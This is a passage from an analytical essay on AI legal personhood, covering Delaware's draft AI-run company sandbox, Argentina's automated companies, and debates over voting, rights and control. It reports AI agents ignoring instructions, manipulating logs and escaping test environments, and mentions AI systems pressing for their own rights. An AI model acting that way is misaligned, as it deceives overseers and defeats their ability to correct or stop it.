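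Tern Space AIC can test its service only on organisations, because the draft's definition of a customer leaves out individuals. Before it deals with a fish wholesaler, it must tell the wholesaler that the service is a temporary test, that Tern has a liability shield, and that the state does not endorse the service. It must also say where to complain. By going ahead, the wholesaler accepts that only Delaware's Court of Chancery, a business court without juries, can hear a dispute.

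In the eighth month the agent sends a load of fish in a refrigerated lorry whose inspection certificate has expired, and the fish spoils. The expiry date was in the agent's files. If Tern's human staff had booked the lorry, the wholesaler might have needed to prove that one of them had seen the date. Under the draft, a court presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent possesses, retains or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its actions and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably foresee. The court would therefore presume that the AIC knew the certificate had expired, and it might even presume that the agent intended the fish to spoil, although a clerk who made the same mistake would only have been careless.

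These presumptions replace the human minds that company law normally examines. They are very broad, because a large AI model can derive an enormous number of facts from its training, and no ordinary firm has to answer for everything its employees could have worked out. The draft does not specify what evidence would rebut a presumption, and Fasken considers it uncertain how the presumptions would work in practice. The presumptions also do not apply to Tern. They make it easier for the wholesaler to win against the AIC, which helps the wholesaler only if the AIC can pay.

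Two months later the agent's developer withdraws the model, leaving Tern Space AIC without a manager. Tern must run the AIC itself and appoint another AI agent within 30 days. The wholesaler still has its claim against the AIC, which also keeps all its other obligations. It does not matter whether an instance or a whole model signed a contract for an AIC, because the registered company is the party to the contract and remains so when its software is replaced.

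The replacement agent starts selling cargo insurance, which is outside the statement of purpose. The official in charge of the sandbox (the Secretary of State or someone the Secretary chooses) now has grounds to suspend Tern's participation immediately and order the AIC's dissolution. Tern can appeal to the committee but no further. The Secretary of State, the Attorney General or a creditor can also take the slower route of asking the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that lacks capital, breaks the law, exceeds its purpose or has had no AI agent for 30 days. Tern itself could have dissolved the company at any time, and the test had to end within 24 months.

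Once dissolution begins, the AIC collects what it is owed, pays its creditors and gives Tern whatever remains. If it writes to known creditors, they have at least 120 days to submit claims, and if it publishes a notice, most other claims expire after three years. Tern then files a certificate of cancellation, and the company ceases to exist. Tern must also be able to terminate the agent at this point, although ending a company and deactivating its software are separate acts.

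### How much would the owner risk?

*Alternative Entities* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Ann Lipton, a professor of corporate law, has questioned whether an AIC would give its owner the liability protection that the drafters intend. The draft's text gives some grounds for that doubt.

The liability shield looks strong at first, because a member does not owe an AIC's debts merely by being its member. A victim might argue that the AIC was only the member's tool or acted as the member's agent, but both arguments fail if the AIC had adequate capital when the harm occurred.

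The exceptions are wider than most summaries suggest. The member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, and the draft counts a violation as wilful even if the person did not know, but should have known, that the law prohibited the conduct. The member is also liable if it allowed business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the statement of purpose, an exception that Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez do not mention. The shield also does not cover the member's own conduct, so if Tern trained the agent carelessly, the wholesaler could try to sue Tern.

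The capital rules raise a bigger doubt. To have adequate capital, an AIC must have enough for its kind of business and be able to stay in business and pay its debts as they become due. It must hold cash or near-cash securities worth at least a minimum that the Secretary of State sets, and its total assets must exceed its liabilities plus that minimum. The draft gives no figure for the minimum, so the amounts below are invented.

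| Tern Space AIC | Before the fish spoils | After a court awards $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| Total liabilities | $150,000 | $650,000 |
| Minimum capital | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Assets needed to pass the test | More than $350,000 | More than $850,000 |

Under ordinary limited liability, the creditors would share $450,000 and lose the other $200,000. But the draft also requires the member to make whatever further contributions are necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and it lets a creditor enforce this duty. Read literally, the duty would require Tern to pay in more than $400,000, enough to pay every creditor in full. That would remove most of the protection of limited liability. A court might confine the duty to ordinary business losses, because otherwise the rule that members do not owe the company's debts would mean very little. Nobody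 can be sure which reading a court would adopt, and a prudent owner would probably want to know before applying.

The draft also changes who owes fiduciary duties to the company. In an ordinary corporation the managers do, but in an AIC the member owes it loyalty and care, and the draft lists no such duties for the AI agent. This supplies the accountable party that the objection says is missing. But since only the member can sue in the AIC's name, it is hard to see who would enforce these duties while the company is trading, unless the member sued itself.

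Other critics worry instead that the shield would work. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects an "overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Jenkins wonders why anyone would want to protect the owners of such systems at all. Frank Burns, a Delaware state representative, thinks the protection would encourage firms to use riskier models, a version of the familiar worry that limited liability makes firms less careful. These criticisms and Lipton's put the drafters in an awkward position. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the shield is the incentive for joining the trial. Firms would have little reason to apply if it were weak, but a strong shield would leave some victims unpaid.

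### Is there a problem for the AIC to solve?

Supporters argue that AI agents will do business whether or not legislators approve. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez want to "wrap AI in legal form" so that victims have a definite entity to sue and officials can monitor the agents. They warn that the activity will otherwise move offshore and onto anonymous networks that no court can reach.

This argument is good where nobody can tell who operates an agent, but weak for the firms that would actually apply. Tern Freight is already a definite target. If its AI agent ruins a load of fish, the wholesaler can sue Tern and collect from all of its assets. Forming an AIC would leave the wholesaler with a target that has fewer assets. People who want to remain anonymous also have no reason to submit their criminal records and business plans to a committee in Delaware. University of Pennsylvania law professor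 David Hoffman calls the idea "a solution in search of a problem", according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’: Delaware pursues AI-run companies initiative*.

The better argument for the trial is that it would let officials see how often AI-run companies break contracts or exceed their purpose before such companies become common. That benefit depends on accurate records. Fasken mentions recent incidents in which AI agents ignored instructions and manipulated logs, so an agent might alter the evidence that officials use to judge it. Krista Griffith, a state representative who helped prepare the draft, says an attorney would review the logs, but the June text requires only that the agent keep signed records. The public would see little of this evidence directly, because the draft exempts participants' records from Delaware's freedom of information law.

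Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the draft, replies that incidents of AI agents escaping from test environments are irrelevant. He says those environments were technical sandboxes meant to contain software, while Delaware's sandbox is a legal framework with rules and a time limit. He compares them to a firewall and a fire code, and says nobody scraps the fire code when a fire gets through a wall. The distinction is correct, but the escapes still matter because the draft relies on Tern's sworn statement that it can terminate the agent, and an escape from a technical sandbox is evidence about whether such statements are reliable.

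Delaware also has a financial motive. More than two million companies have their legal home there, and their taxes and fees bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new type of company would greatly benefit state revenues. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year. This gives Delaware a reason to welcome AI-run companies whose accidents may happen outside the state, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

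As of late November 2026, nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature, which returns in January 2027. At the end of October, the AI Commission still had questions about the draft and had not sent it to Governor Matt Meyer, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). That week James Comer, the Republican chair of the main investigative committee in the US House of Representatives, asked Meyer for all of his administration's documents on the proposal. Comer was concerned that it could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless harm. Meyer dismissed the letter as election politics. Because the bill imposes a tax, it would need the support of three-fifths of the members of each house. It would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature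 extended it.

### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's proposal was less radical than Delaware's, though it sounded more so. In June 2026 President Javier Milei announced a bill to create "non-human corporations". Writing in the Financial Times, he described companies with no human staff, whose AI agents or robots would "exercise independent judgment in unpredictable environments". Press coverage such as Perfil's *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos* (2026) also said the law would allow companies without humans.

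The bill would require every "automated company" to have a human administrator to oversee its operations, according to a July 2026 report by the Singaporean news channel CNA. Other companies could use AI to make management decisions, but their administrators would have to supervise the results. The company would be liable for any damage that its AI or algorithms caused. Diego Duprat, a law professor who co-wrote the bill, said that automated companies already exist in some forms, such as supermarkets without cashiers. So the bill mostly gives a legal name to businesses with few or no employees. It does not make an AI system a person, or even, as in Delaware, a company's manager.

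The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari criticised Milei's announcement, warning that giving AI too much power may reduce corporate accountability. His warning applies better to the company Milei described than to the one in the bill, which requires a human administrator. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a centre for corporate governance at the University of Delaware, thought it would be "too wild a first step" to remove human agency altogether. But a human administrator addresses Harari's concern only if that person can really oversee the business. Someone who administered hundreds of automated companies, each making thousands of decisions a day, would meet the requirement on paper but supervise almost nothing. The requirement would at least identify someone to blame, which has some value, though it is hardly fair to blame a person who could not have prevented the harm.

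The automated company is a small part of a general reform of Argentine company law promoted by the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger. The Senate took up the bill in June and then set it aside. On 11 August the government's senators revived it in committee despite criticism (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). Later that month the committee heard from specialists who disagreed about the bill (La Prensa, *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*, 2026). The bill's progress after August is unclear.

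### Object, fictional person or legal identity

In both proposals the AI system remains an object while the company around it is a person. Alexander and colleagues consider whether the law could keep treating AI systems as objects as these systems become more like human beings. They compare three ways of classifying future AI systems and ask which would leave the law most coherent in the long run, meaning that its rules fit together without contradictions or a growing list of special exceptions. Their analysis covers liability, copyright, family law, civil rights, citizenship and AI safety regulation.

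The simplest option is to keep treating all AI systems as objects. A second is to create a "fictional" legal person for each sufficiently advanced system, meaning a person of the corporate kind, whose rights the law can restrict or withdraw. The third is legal identity, which means recognising the system itself as the law recognises a human being, with rights that the state could not simply remove, such as due process and freedom from slavery.

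Alexander and colleagues tentatively prefer legal identity for at least some advanced systems. They think that fictional personhood would solve some problems but create others, and that mixing the three approaches would probably make the law even less coherent. Delaware's draft can illustrate the difficulty. Suppose a woman wants to leave her savings to a robot companion. The law does not let an object inherit, so her lawyer sets up an AIC managed by the robot's software, and she leaves the money to the AIC. The robot would gain no enforceable rights from this arrangement. The AIC's member could pay the money out to itself, provided that enough capital remained, replace the software, or dissolve the company and keep whatever was left.

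The same features are an advantage for Tern Freight, because a business wants to be able to replace its software and close a subsidiary that loses money. The case against fictional personhood is therefore strong for AI systems that people come to treat as companions or family, but it has little bearing on systems that sell space in lorries. The case also depends on a prediction about how people will live with AI systems.

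Coherence also has limits as a standard. A consistent legal system can be unjust, and the law already tolerates much inconsistency, for example by protecting animals from cruelty while classing them as property. If an AI system could suffer, that would be a better reason to recognise it than legal consistency. Many people would accept some inconsistency rather than give a system that could not suffer rights that no legislature could take back.

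The paper gives the objection some support. Alexander and colleagues understand fictional persons as ways of organising the rights and duties of existing people, which is why they regard a river with legal personhood as an organisation of human beings. On that understanding, a company with no people would not be a fictional person, because its rights would belong to nobody.

### Personhood or missing people

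Bayern's ownerless LLC is the clearest target for the objection, but it involves no AI personhood, because the software that controls it is legally a thing. A law forbidding courts to recognise AI systems as persons might leave such a company untouched, whereas a rule that every company must have an identifiable owner with enough money to cover its liabilities would prevent it. An AI system could also be a legal person without removing humans from the company. In the arrangement that Rhee imagines, an AI person might manage a firm whose shareholders were all human and could dismiss it.

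An AI system that became a legal person, had no owner and traded for itself would resemble a company with no member. Legislators could require it to hold capital, keep records and submit to inspection, as Delaware would require of an AIC, and those rules might replace much of what human owners and managers contribute. They would not replace a manager's fear of prison or a bad conscience, which matter most for harms that money cannot repair. Kurki suggests that the threat of being disabled could deter a machine. That threat is a possible substitute, but no legal system has tried it.

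So the objection is a strong reason to insist that somebody be accountable for every company, whether people or software manage it. It counts against AI personhood only where nobody would be accountable for the AI person.

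## Would AI persons weaken the legal standing of human beings?

Giving every AI person an accountable owner would protect the people who trade with it, but it would not protect human voters if AI persons could also vote. Opponents fear that human beings would keep all their rights but that those rights would become less valuable, much as a company's existing shares lose value when it issues new ones. This could happen in three ways. AI systems could be copied until humans were a minority of right-holders. The rights of AI persons would also conflict with those of humans, and humans would lose some of these conflicts. Finally, being a person might no longer be special if a great many things were persons.

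### Copying voters

Suppose a district has 100,000 human voters, and the law gives every instance of an AI model its own vote. A business that runs 200,000 instances would control two-thirds of the 300,000 votes, enough to outvote all the humans combined.

The business would rarely need that many instances. If 60,000 humans voted and split 52% to 48%, the leading candidate would be ahead by 2,400 votes, so 2,401 instances voting for the other candidate could reverse the result. The business could start them on the morning of the election and stop them once they had voted.

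In *Should AIs be people too?*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, Brakel (2026) argues that "one person, one vote" assumes nobody can mass-produce persons. An AI system could become millions of near-identical copies overnight, with essentially the same interests. Human populations grow too, but a child takes 18 years to reach voting age and may then disagree with its parents.

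A small version of this has already happened with companies. In a 2018 referendum in Newark, Delaware, where companies that owned property could vote, one property manager cast 31 votes on behalf of 31 companies. The city later took the vote away from companies.

The obvious remedy is to count all the copies as one person. But then the law has to say what that one person is.

| What counts as one person | Votes for 200,000 identical copies | How the owner could get more |
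|---|---|---|
| The instance | 200,000 | Start more instances |
| The weights | 1 | Alter each copy's weights slightly |
| The character | 1 | Write more characters |

If the law treats a model's weights as the person, everyone who uses that model shares a single voter. Two customers may have given their agents opposite instructions, and the weights don't show which agent should cast the vote. The owner could also retrain each copy slightly and claim that they are 200,000 different persons. Legislators might require models to differ substantially before counting them separately, but identical twins each get a vote however alike they are.

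A character is a lasting combination of name, memories and manner, which might survive when an operator replaces the underlying model. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) focuses on something similar, long-running agents that remember past dealings and adapt to them, rather than on the models that power them. This focus suits contracts, because a trading partner wants to deal with the same agent next month. It is less helpful for elections, because an owner could write 200,000 characters with different names and memories, and they would be harder to recognise as copies than identical instances are.

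In *AIs are not people* (2026), the former AI researcher Taylor Belrose draws a much stronger conclusion from copying. Belrose argues that software which people can copy, reset and repeat endlessly is not a unique individual, and so can never be conscious or have moral status. The counting problem doesn't support that conclusion, because making an exact duplicate of a human being, as in Solum's thought experiment, would not stop the original from being conscious. Copying does show that a headcount is an unfair way to share power with beings that somebody can produce at will.

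The problem is also limited to things that the law allots per person, such as votes and seats on a jury. It does not extend to renting warehouses, because 200,000 instances that rented one each would each have to pay rent.

### Speech and lawsuits

Brakel extends the argument to free speech. Speaking takes a human time and effort, while an AI system needs very little of either. If each of the district's 100,000 voters wrote to the council once a year and each of the 200,000 instances wrote once a day, the council would receive 730 AI letters for every human one. If AI systems had a right to free speech, the council could do little to stop them.

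Most of this could happen without personhood. *Avatarobots and the crisis of democracy* (Voinea, 2026) describes how human-like digital agents can fabricate "synthetic majorities", making an opinion look far more popular than it is. An operator can use such agents whether or not they are legal persons. Personhood would let an agent go to court in its own name when officials tried to restrain it. Brakel expects AI systems to challenge even modest safeguards, such as a duty to label AI-generated content, and thinks some of the challenges might succeed. However, a company that dislikes a labelling rule can already challenge it.

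Lawsuits are easier to control than votes because a court can charge a fee for each one and penalise people who keep bringing hopeless claims. But fees would not deter a rich owner of AI systems, and judges' time is limited. If AI persons filed ten times as many cases as humans did, humans would still have the right to sue but would wait much longer for their cases to be heard.

### When rights conflict

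A right usually limits what somebody else may do. In a power shortage, for example, a grid operator might have to cut off either a data centre or a town. If the AI systems in the data centre are property, shutting them down costs their owner money, and the choice is easy. If they are persons with a right to keep running, the operator must weigh that right against the residents' need for heating, and may sometimes have to cut off the town.

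*Full Rights Dilemma* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) is about AI systems of "debatable" personhood, which might reasonably be considered persons or not. Giving such systems full rights could mean sacrificing human beings for them. That would be reasonable if the systems mattered as much as people, but dreadful if they didn't, and they might have no interests at all. Refusing them full rights risks seriously wronging actual persons.

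Copying makes the dilemma worse. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that the instances of some model are persons. With 200,000 instances, the expected number of persons is 20,000, although either all of them are persons or none are. An official who decided by expected numbers would put a large enough data centre ahead of the town. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015) supports rights for AI systems, but concedes that moral theories developed without AI in mind might fail when applied to such strange minds.

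However, courts don't usually decide cases by counting the parties on each side. Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that American law's ordinary methods for balancing rights would also work for AI persons. Even an AI system's right to continued existence would give way, at least to a reversible suspension, when human beings needed protection from catastrophic harm. Humans would therefore probably win the most serious conflicts, but they would lose their current freedom to make decisions about machines without giving reasons. In the example, the grid operator might have to hear the data centre's case while the town got colder.

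### Would personhood stop being special?

Siraganian makes a different argument in *Two Problems with Personhood* (2026), an excerpt from her book on the subject. She argues that widening personhood requires "an impoverished notion of personhood". A definition that includes companies, animals and algorithms has to leave out whatever they lack, such as obligations to other people and a place in a community. That leaves a bare holder of rights, which is a fair description of a company. She thinks human beings then come to understand themselves as bare holders of rights too. She draws on the French philosopher Simone Weil, who wrote in the 1940s that the idea of rights has "a commercial flavour" and misses what is sacred in a human being.

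People have misused this type of argument before. In 1792 Thomas Taylor responded to Mary Wollstonecraft's defence of women's rights with a parody, *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*, which predicted treatises on the rights of vegetables and minerals. Women's rights did not make equality meaningless. But the comparison does not refute Siraganian's argument, because women meet any serious definition of a person as fully as men do, so including them did not require a weaker definition.

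A better objection is that the law can use the word "person" for two statuses without confusing them. Companies had been legal persons for centuries when the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and hardly anyone thinks that human dignity depends on registration, as a company's legal personhood usually does.

The two statuses can nevertheless merge, at least in theory. Leibo and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, hold that all personhood is a status a community confers because it is useful, which they say partly dissolves the distinction between natural and juridical persons. A critic could reply that a community might then find some human beings' personhood no longer useful. Leibo and colleagues could answer that communities have always had this power, as slavery shows. But opponents of slavery said that the law was wrong about what enslaved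 people were, which is harder to say if personhood is only what a community decides.

### The rights monster

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) use the fear of dilution to argue against nearly all rights for AI systems. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist who runs Bicameral Labs, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute. They examine natural personhood, which an entity deserves because of what it is, separately from "juristic" personhood, their term for the practical status that companies have. The distinction is old. Pope Innocent IV is traditionally credited with the idea of the fictional person, in a 1250 commentary on the rights of monasteries. He held that these rights differed in kind from human ones because a monastery has no soul.

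Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. An entity deserves natural personhood only if it has a unified consciousness that lasts over time and includes strongly positive and negative experiences.
2. Current AI systems are probably not conscious, and if they are, their consciousness is not of this kind.
3. So no current AI system deserves natural personhood.
4. If AI systems got the rights that companies have, they would go on to get much fuller rights, whether or not they deserved them.
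5. AI systems with those rights would disempower human beings.
6. So the law should not make AI systems persons of either kind.

They base the first step on the reasons for recognising human beings as legal persons. Each of us is a rational being with a continuing stream of experience, which can go well or badly for us. This explains protections well, such as the right not to be tortured, but it explains powers less well, as the example of companies shows.

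*Artificial Persons* (2026) disputes the special place of consciousness even in natural personhood. It argues that two "moral powers" described by the American philosopher John Rawls are about as important as sentience. These are the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form, revise and pursue an idea of a good life. An AI system with both might have a claim to personhood even if it felt nothing. The paper calls its argument theoretical and recommends that researchers start measuring AI systems' progress towards these powers.

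For the second step, Hoel and Aguirre argue from the architecture of current neural networks that consciousness is unlikely, though they don't rule out artificial consciousness. They add that the newest systems increasingly resemble swarms. One model may be running as thousands of instances, which talk to different people, start further agents and disappear when they finish. A human being's experiences all belong to one continuing self. If one instance among thousands suffered for a minute and then stopped running, it would be hard to say whether the violated rights belonged to that instance, which no longer exists, or to the model, whose other instances felt nothing. This argument is much weaker for a single agent that runs for years and remembers what happened to it.

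The fourth step, the slippery slope, rests more on assumption. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, gives three reasons to expect it. People see human qualities in AI systems more readily than in companies, AI systems can argue for their own rights, and companies have already gained many of the rights that humans have. Ehrett similarly notes that law develops by analogy, so lawyers could build a case for AI personhood on the rights of business corporations. These points make pressure for further rights likely, but they do not show that legislators and judges would give in. How hard AI systems press for rights will also depend partly on how developers train them.

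Hoel also claims that an AI running a company "inherits" all the company's rights, including the right to spend money on elections. This isn't quite accurate, since the AI would use those rights without acquiring them, as a human chief executive does. But it could still direct the company's political spending without having rights of its own.

Hoel supports the fifth step by saying that the purpose of rights is freedom from control, and that AI voters would soon outnumber human voters because operators can copy AI systems. The first claim is true of the right to liberty, but a right to hold a bank account gives its holder very little freedom from control. The second assumes that AI systems would get the vote.

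The paper's title recalls the "utility monster", which the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined in 1974 and which Hoel and Aguirre also discuss. The monster gets so much more happiness out of everything than we do that anyone who wanted to maximise total happiness would have to sacrifice us to it. Nozick thought individuals had rights that nobody could override for the sake of the total. Those rights would not protect us from a rights monster, because it would have rights too, as would every copy its operator could afford.

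### Building AI that could not deserve rights

Hoel and Aguirre recommend that natural persons control all AI systems, that the systems be on a register, and that courts be able to read the reasons for their decisions, so that nobody can use an AI system as a shield against liability. They also want developers to adopt "qualiaphobic" neural networks, which would have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the painfulness of pain.)

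In *Introducing: Qualiaphobic AI* (2026), Hoel argues that developers can avoid making conscious AI without knowing what consciousness is, as long as they build systems that no theory of consciousness could count as conscious. In his follow-up, *The Moral Mandate for AI Non-consciousness*, he argues that it would be deeply immoral to make conscious beings serve us and then adjust their minds until they were happy about it. Denying rights to AI systems would be easier to defend if they were not conscious, because then it would wrong no one.

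It may not be possible. *Anima, Bicameral*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, identifies three methods in Hoel's proposal and finds serious obstacles to each:

- Developers could use networks in which information flows only forwards, but nobody knows how to prove that such networks are not conscious.
- They could remove the internal features that resemble those linked to human consciousness, but models need some of these features for reasoning in several steps, and similar ones tend to grow back in places that are hard to find.
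- They could make the AI more like a table of ready-made answers, but a complete table would be unimaginably large.

The newsletter *AI #197* criticises a comparable proposal from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, arguing that it would harm AI systems' abilities and alignment and create an adversarial relationship with them. If *Artificial Persons* is right about the moral powers, an AI system without consciousness could still have a claim to personhood.

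### Granting rights singly

Leibo and colleagues would grant an AI system only the parts of legal personhood that solve a particular problem, rather than treat it as a mere thing or give it everything a human being has. Under what they call "sanctionability without suffrage", a court could penalise an AI agent that could never vote. Each agent would need an "address", a stable identity through which people could find it and hold it to its obligations, perhaps an entry in a register. Hoel and Aguirre also want a register, but to make sure that a human being remains responsible.

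In *Personhood for digital minds is good* (2026), the blogger Sam Harsimony similarly proposes giving AI systems market rights and liability now and considering voting rights later. People who fear a slippery slope worry about that later step, though the plan doesn't commit anyone to taking it.

Other proposals would grant all rights and duties at once. *MVP* (2025), short for "minimal viable person", recommends changing the legal definition of "natural person" to include any entity capable of consciousness, selfhood and rational agency. Many statutes in the G7 countries use that term, so a single amendment would automatically extend rights and duties to qualifying AI systems. The dilution objection is very strong against this method because legislators could create millions of potential voters without debating whether AI systems should vote.

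A narrower ban would address the worry about voting. Legislators could reserve voting, public office and jury service for human beings and leave property and contracts for separate debate. American law already treats companies as persons for some purposes but not others. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution protects every "person", which the Supreme Court has taken to include companies since the 1880s. The same amendment distributes seats in Congress according to the number of "persons" in each state, but that count has never included companies.

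Hoel would presumably reply that AI persons could use the rights they did have to campaign against the ban. A constitutional amendment would be harder to overturn than a statute, but it could still be repealed. The history of companies provides about two centuries of evidence on whether limited rights tend to grow into full ones.

### What corporate rights cost human beings

Supporters of AI personhood can point out that earlier extensions did not obviously take rights away from existing persons. According to Brakel, a campaign group called the United Foundation for AI Rights compares bans on AI personhood to the laws that denied women the vote. Women's suffrage roughly halved each man's share of the total vote, but men lost nothing they were entitled to keep, because women had an equal claim to vote. The comparison therefore supports AI personhood only if AI systems have an equal claim too,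 which is disputed. Companies are a better test, because they acquired rights without any moral claim of their own.

The Fourteenth Amendment was adopted in 1868, mainly to protect people who had recently been slaves. In 1912, a scholar counted the Supreme Court's cases under it and found 312 about companies and only 28 about African Americans, according to law professor Adam Winkler's history of corporate rights. Companies made the most use of the amendment, but these counts don't show that they deprived anyone else of its protection, since the Court had its own reasons for tolerating segregation.

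*Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Pasquale, 2024) argues that corporate rights are the best analogy for robot rights, and that the most important effect of corporate rights has been to undermine the rights of workers, consumers and voters. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) likewise accuses the rich of using corporate personhood to gain privileges and escape accountability.

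History partly supports the concern that giving rights to nonhuman persons can weaken protections for humans. In 1923 a hospital corporation persuaded the Supreme Court that a minimum wage for women in Washington, DC, violated its constitutional right to freedom of contract, and women there lost that protection. But Willie Lyons, a lift operator who had lost her job because of the minimum wage, won a companion case on the same ground. The Court abandoned that reasoning in 1937 without taking personhood away from companies, so the harm came mostly from what the right contained rather than from corporate personhood itself.

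Election spending is a better example of the objection's concern. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Court held that companies may spend unlimited money on political messages, as long as they act independently of candidates. Every citizen still has one vote and the same freedom to speak, but has to compete for attention with much larger budgets. Brakel writes that the thin personhood of companies "stops well short of the vote or free speech". He is right about the vote, but companies in the United States do have free speech rights, which makes his warning stronger.

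Constitutional protection for speech does not depend only on whether the speaker is a legal person. In a 1978 case about companies' spending on referendums, the Court said the question was whether a law restricted speech that the Constitution protects, not whether companies have the same rights as human beings. A court could use that reasoning to protect what an AI system writes, for the benefit of people who read it, while still classing the system as a thing. Limiting AI political speech would therefore require rules about campaign spending and automated accounts, as well as denying AI systems personhood.

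The evidence for a slippery slope is mixed. Companies have gained a series of constitutional rights, as Hoel says, but no American company can vote for a president or a member of Congress. The Supreme Court also decided in 1906 that a company can't refuse to hand over documents because they would incriminate it. Hoel's point that AI systems can speak for themselves is a reason to expect them to push harder for rights than companies have, although companies have always had lawyers to speak for them. Companies may also have had little need to vote once they could spend freely on persuading voters.

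Corporate rights have also protected human beings. In 1958 the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the civil rights organisation, defeated an order to give Alabama its list of members, who would have been in danger if their names had become public. The NAACP was a corporation defending its members' rights. An AI person with no members or shareholders would have no such people to protect. Unless the AI mattered for its own sake, its rights would burden human beings without protecting anyone in this way.

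## Can something be a legal person while someone else controls it?

The NAACP spoke in court for members who had chosen to join and could leave. An AI person would instead have a developer that trained it and usually a customer that paid for it, and either could influence what it asked a court to do. Opponents conclude that the rights of an AI person would in practice belong to whoever controlled it. If the AI could hold a bank account and sue, its controller would in effect have a second account and could sue in the AI's name.

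Control over an AI system can also go deeper than one person's control over another. An employer can threaten an employee who wants to go to court, but the employee still wants to go. A developer can retrain an AI system until it no longer wants to go to court and says it has no complaint. We usually rely on consent to protect people from each other's decisions, but consent protects an AI system very little if the developer can train the system to give it.

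### Who controls a rented AI agent

Many businesses that use AI agents rent the underlying model. Suppose Tern Freight, the imaginary haulage company, rents a model from an AI laboratory and sets it up as an agent that sells space in lorries. Tern and the laboratory then share control of the agent.

| Means of control | What it determines | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The agent's abilities and general tendencies | The laboratory, which may let Tern train a customised version |
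| Standing instructions | The agent's role and limits, in text that the model receives with every task | Tern, within rules that the laboratory sets |
| Tools and money | Which accounts the agent can use and how much it can spend | Tern and its bank |
| Hardware and weights | Whether the agent runs at all, and in how many copies | The laboratory, or a data-centre company that it pays |

If Tern instead downloaded a model with publicly available weights and ran it on its own machines, Tern would hold nearly everything in the table, and the agent would still hold none of it.

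The laboratory and Tern may want different things. Suppose the agent were a legal person and the laboratory doubled its fees. Tern could instruct the agent to sue. The laboratory could retrain the model to advise against suing, or withdraw the model and leave Tern without an agent. The lawsuit would be a dispute between two companies, and naming the agent as the plaintiff would make that harder to see.

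The objection requires only that somebody can change, redirect or stop the agent afterwards, not that they can predict what it will do. In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, Kurki warns that it is easy to overestimate how well programmers can predict an AI system's behaviour, especially if the system learns for itself. Tern may be surprised by what its agent sells and still control it in this sense.

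### Power and accountability

Joanna Bryson, who co-wrote the paper on AI "co-workers", is most concerned about what controllers would do with this power. She wrote the May 2026 blog post *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* in reply to someone who wanted a technical protocol for recognising AI persons. She argues that anything people can manufacture and copy quickly would become "just a vector of power for capital" if it had responsibility. The largest AI models are harder to copy, but she regards them as corporate infrastructure.

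A legal person that can bear responsibility normally also has powers, such as making contracts and holding assets. If AI systems had these powers, anyone rich enough could create thousands of AI persons that appear independent, give them all the same instructions, and act through them.

Companies already allow something similar, however, since registering one takes little time or money and a single owner can have hundreds. Bryson adds that companies are not people either, which may be true morally, but the law does treat them as persons. The law limits the resulting power partly by looking at who controls a group of companies. Competition authorities, for example, generally treat a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiaries as one business. Legislators could likewise treat all AI persons with the same controller as one party. Bryson's argument is therefore a strong reason to identify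 the controller, but a weaker reason to refuse personhood. She also asserts that nobody can build an artefact that is a human being's peer. That would settle the matter if true, but in the post she leaves the case for it to her longer papers.

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), Pope Leo XIV maintains that accountability stays with those who design and deploy AI systems. This principle is compatible with giving an AI system legal duties in addition to those of human beings, but it rules out an AI person that answers for harm in its maker's place. However, the designer and the deployer are often different parties, as with the laboratory and Tern, and the principle does not specify how a court should divide responsibility between them.

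### Children under guardians

A legal person can be under someone else's control, as every young child is. Kurki explains why by distinguishing separateness from independence. Separateness concerns whose rights and debts are at stake. Limited liability, for example, keeps a company's debts separate from its owner's. Independence concerns who makes the decisions and whether anyone else can veto or cancel them.

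A child's property is separate from her father's, even though he may decide how to spend it. His creditors cannot take it, and he cannot merge it with his own. A bank's trading software is neither separate from the bank nor independent of it.

A guardian also owes duties to the child. Kurki describes the relationship as a triangle in which the infant has rights and duties, the guardian manages them in the infant's name, and the infant is supposed to benefit. If the infant inherits a house, the guardian may rent it out but has a legal duty to use the rent for the infant. Tern owes its agent no comparable duty, and if it takes money from an account that the agent uses, it is moving its own money.

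Children also gradually outgrow this control, whereas the owner of a tool has no obligation to prepare it for independence. In Finland, for example, custodians decide the religious membership of children under 12. From 12, nobody can change a child's membership without the child's written consent. From 15, a child can join or leave a religious community with the custodians' written consent, and an adult can decide alone.

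### Subsidiaries under parent companies

A wholly owned subsidiary is a better comparison than a child for AI systems in business, since nobody expects it to become independent with age. Its parent company chooses its directors and can change its purpose or close it, yet courts treat it as a legal person. In 1897 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a boot-making company was a separate person from Aron Salomon, who ran it and owned all but six of its roughly 20,000 shares.

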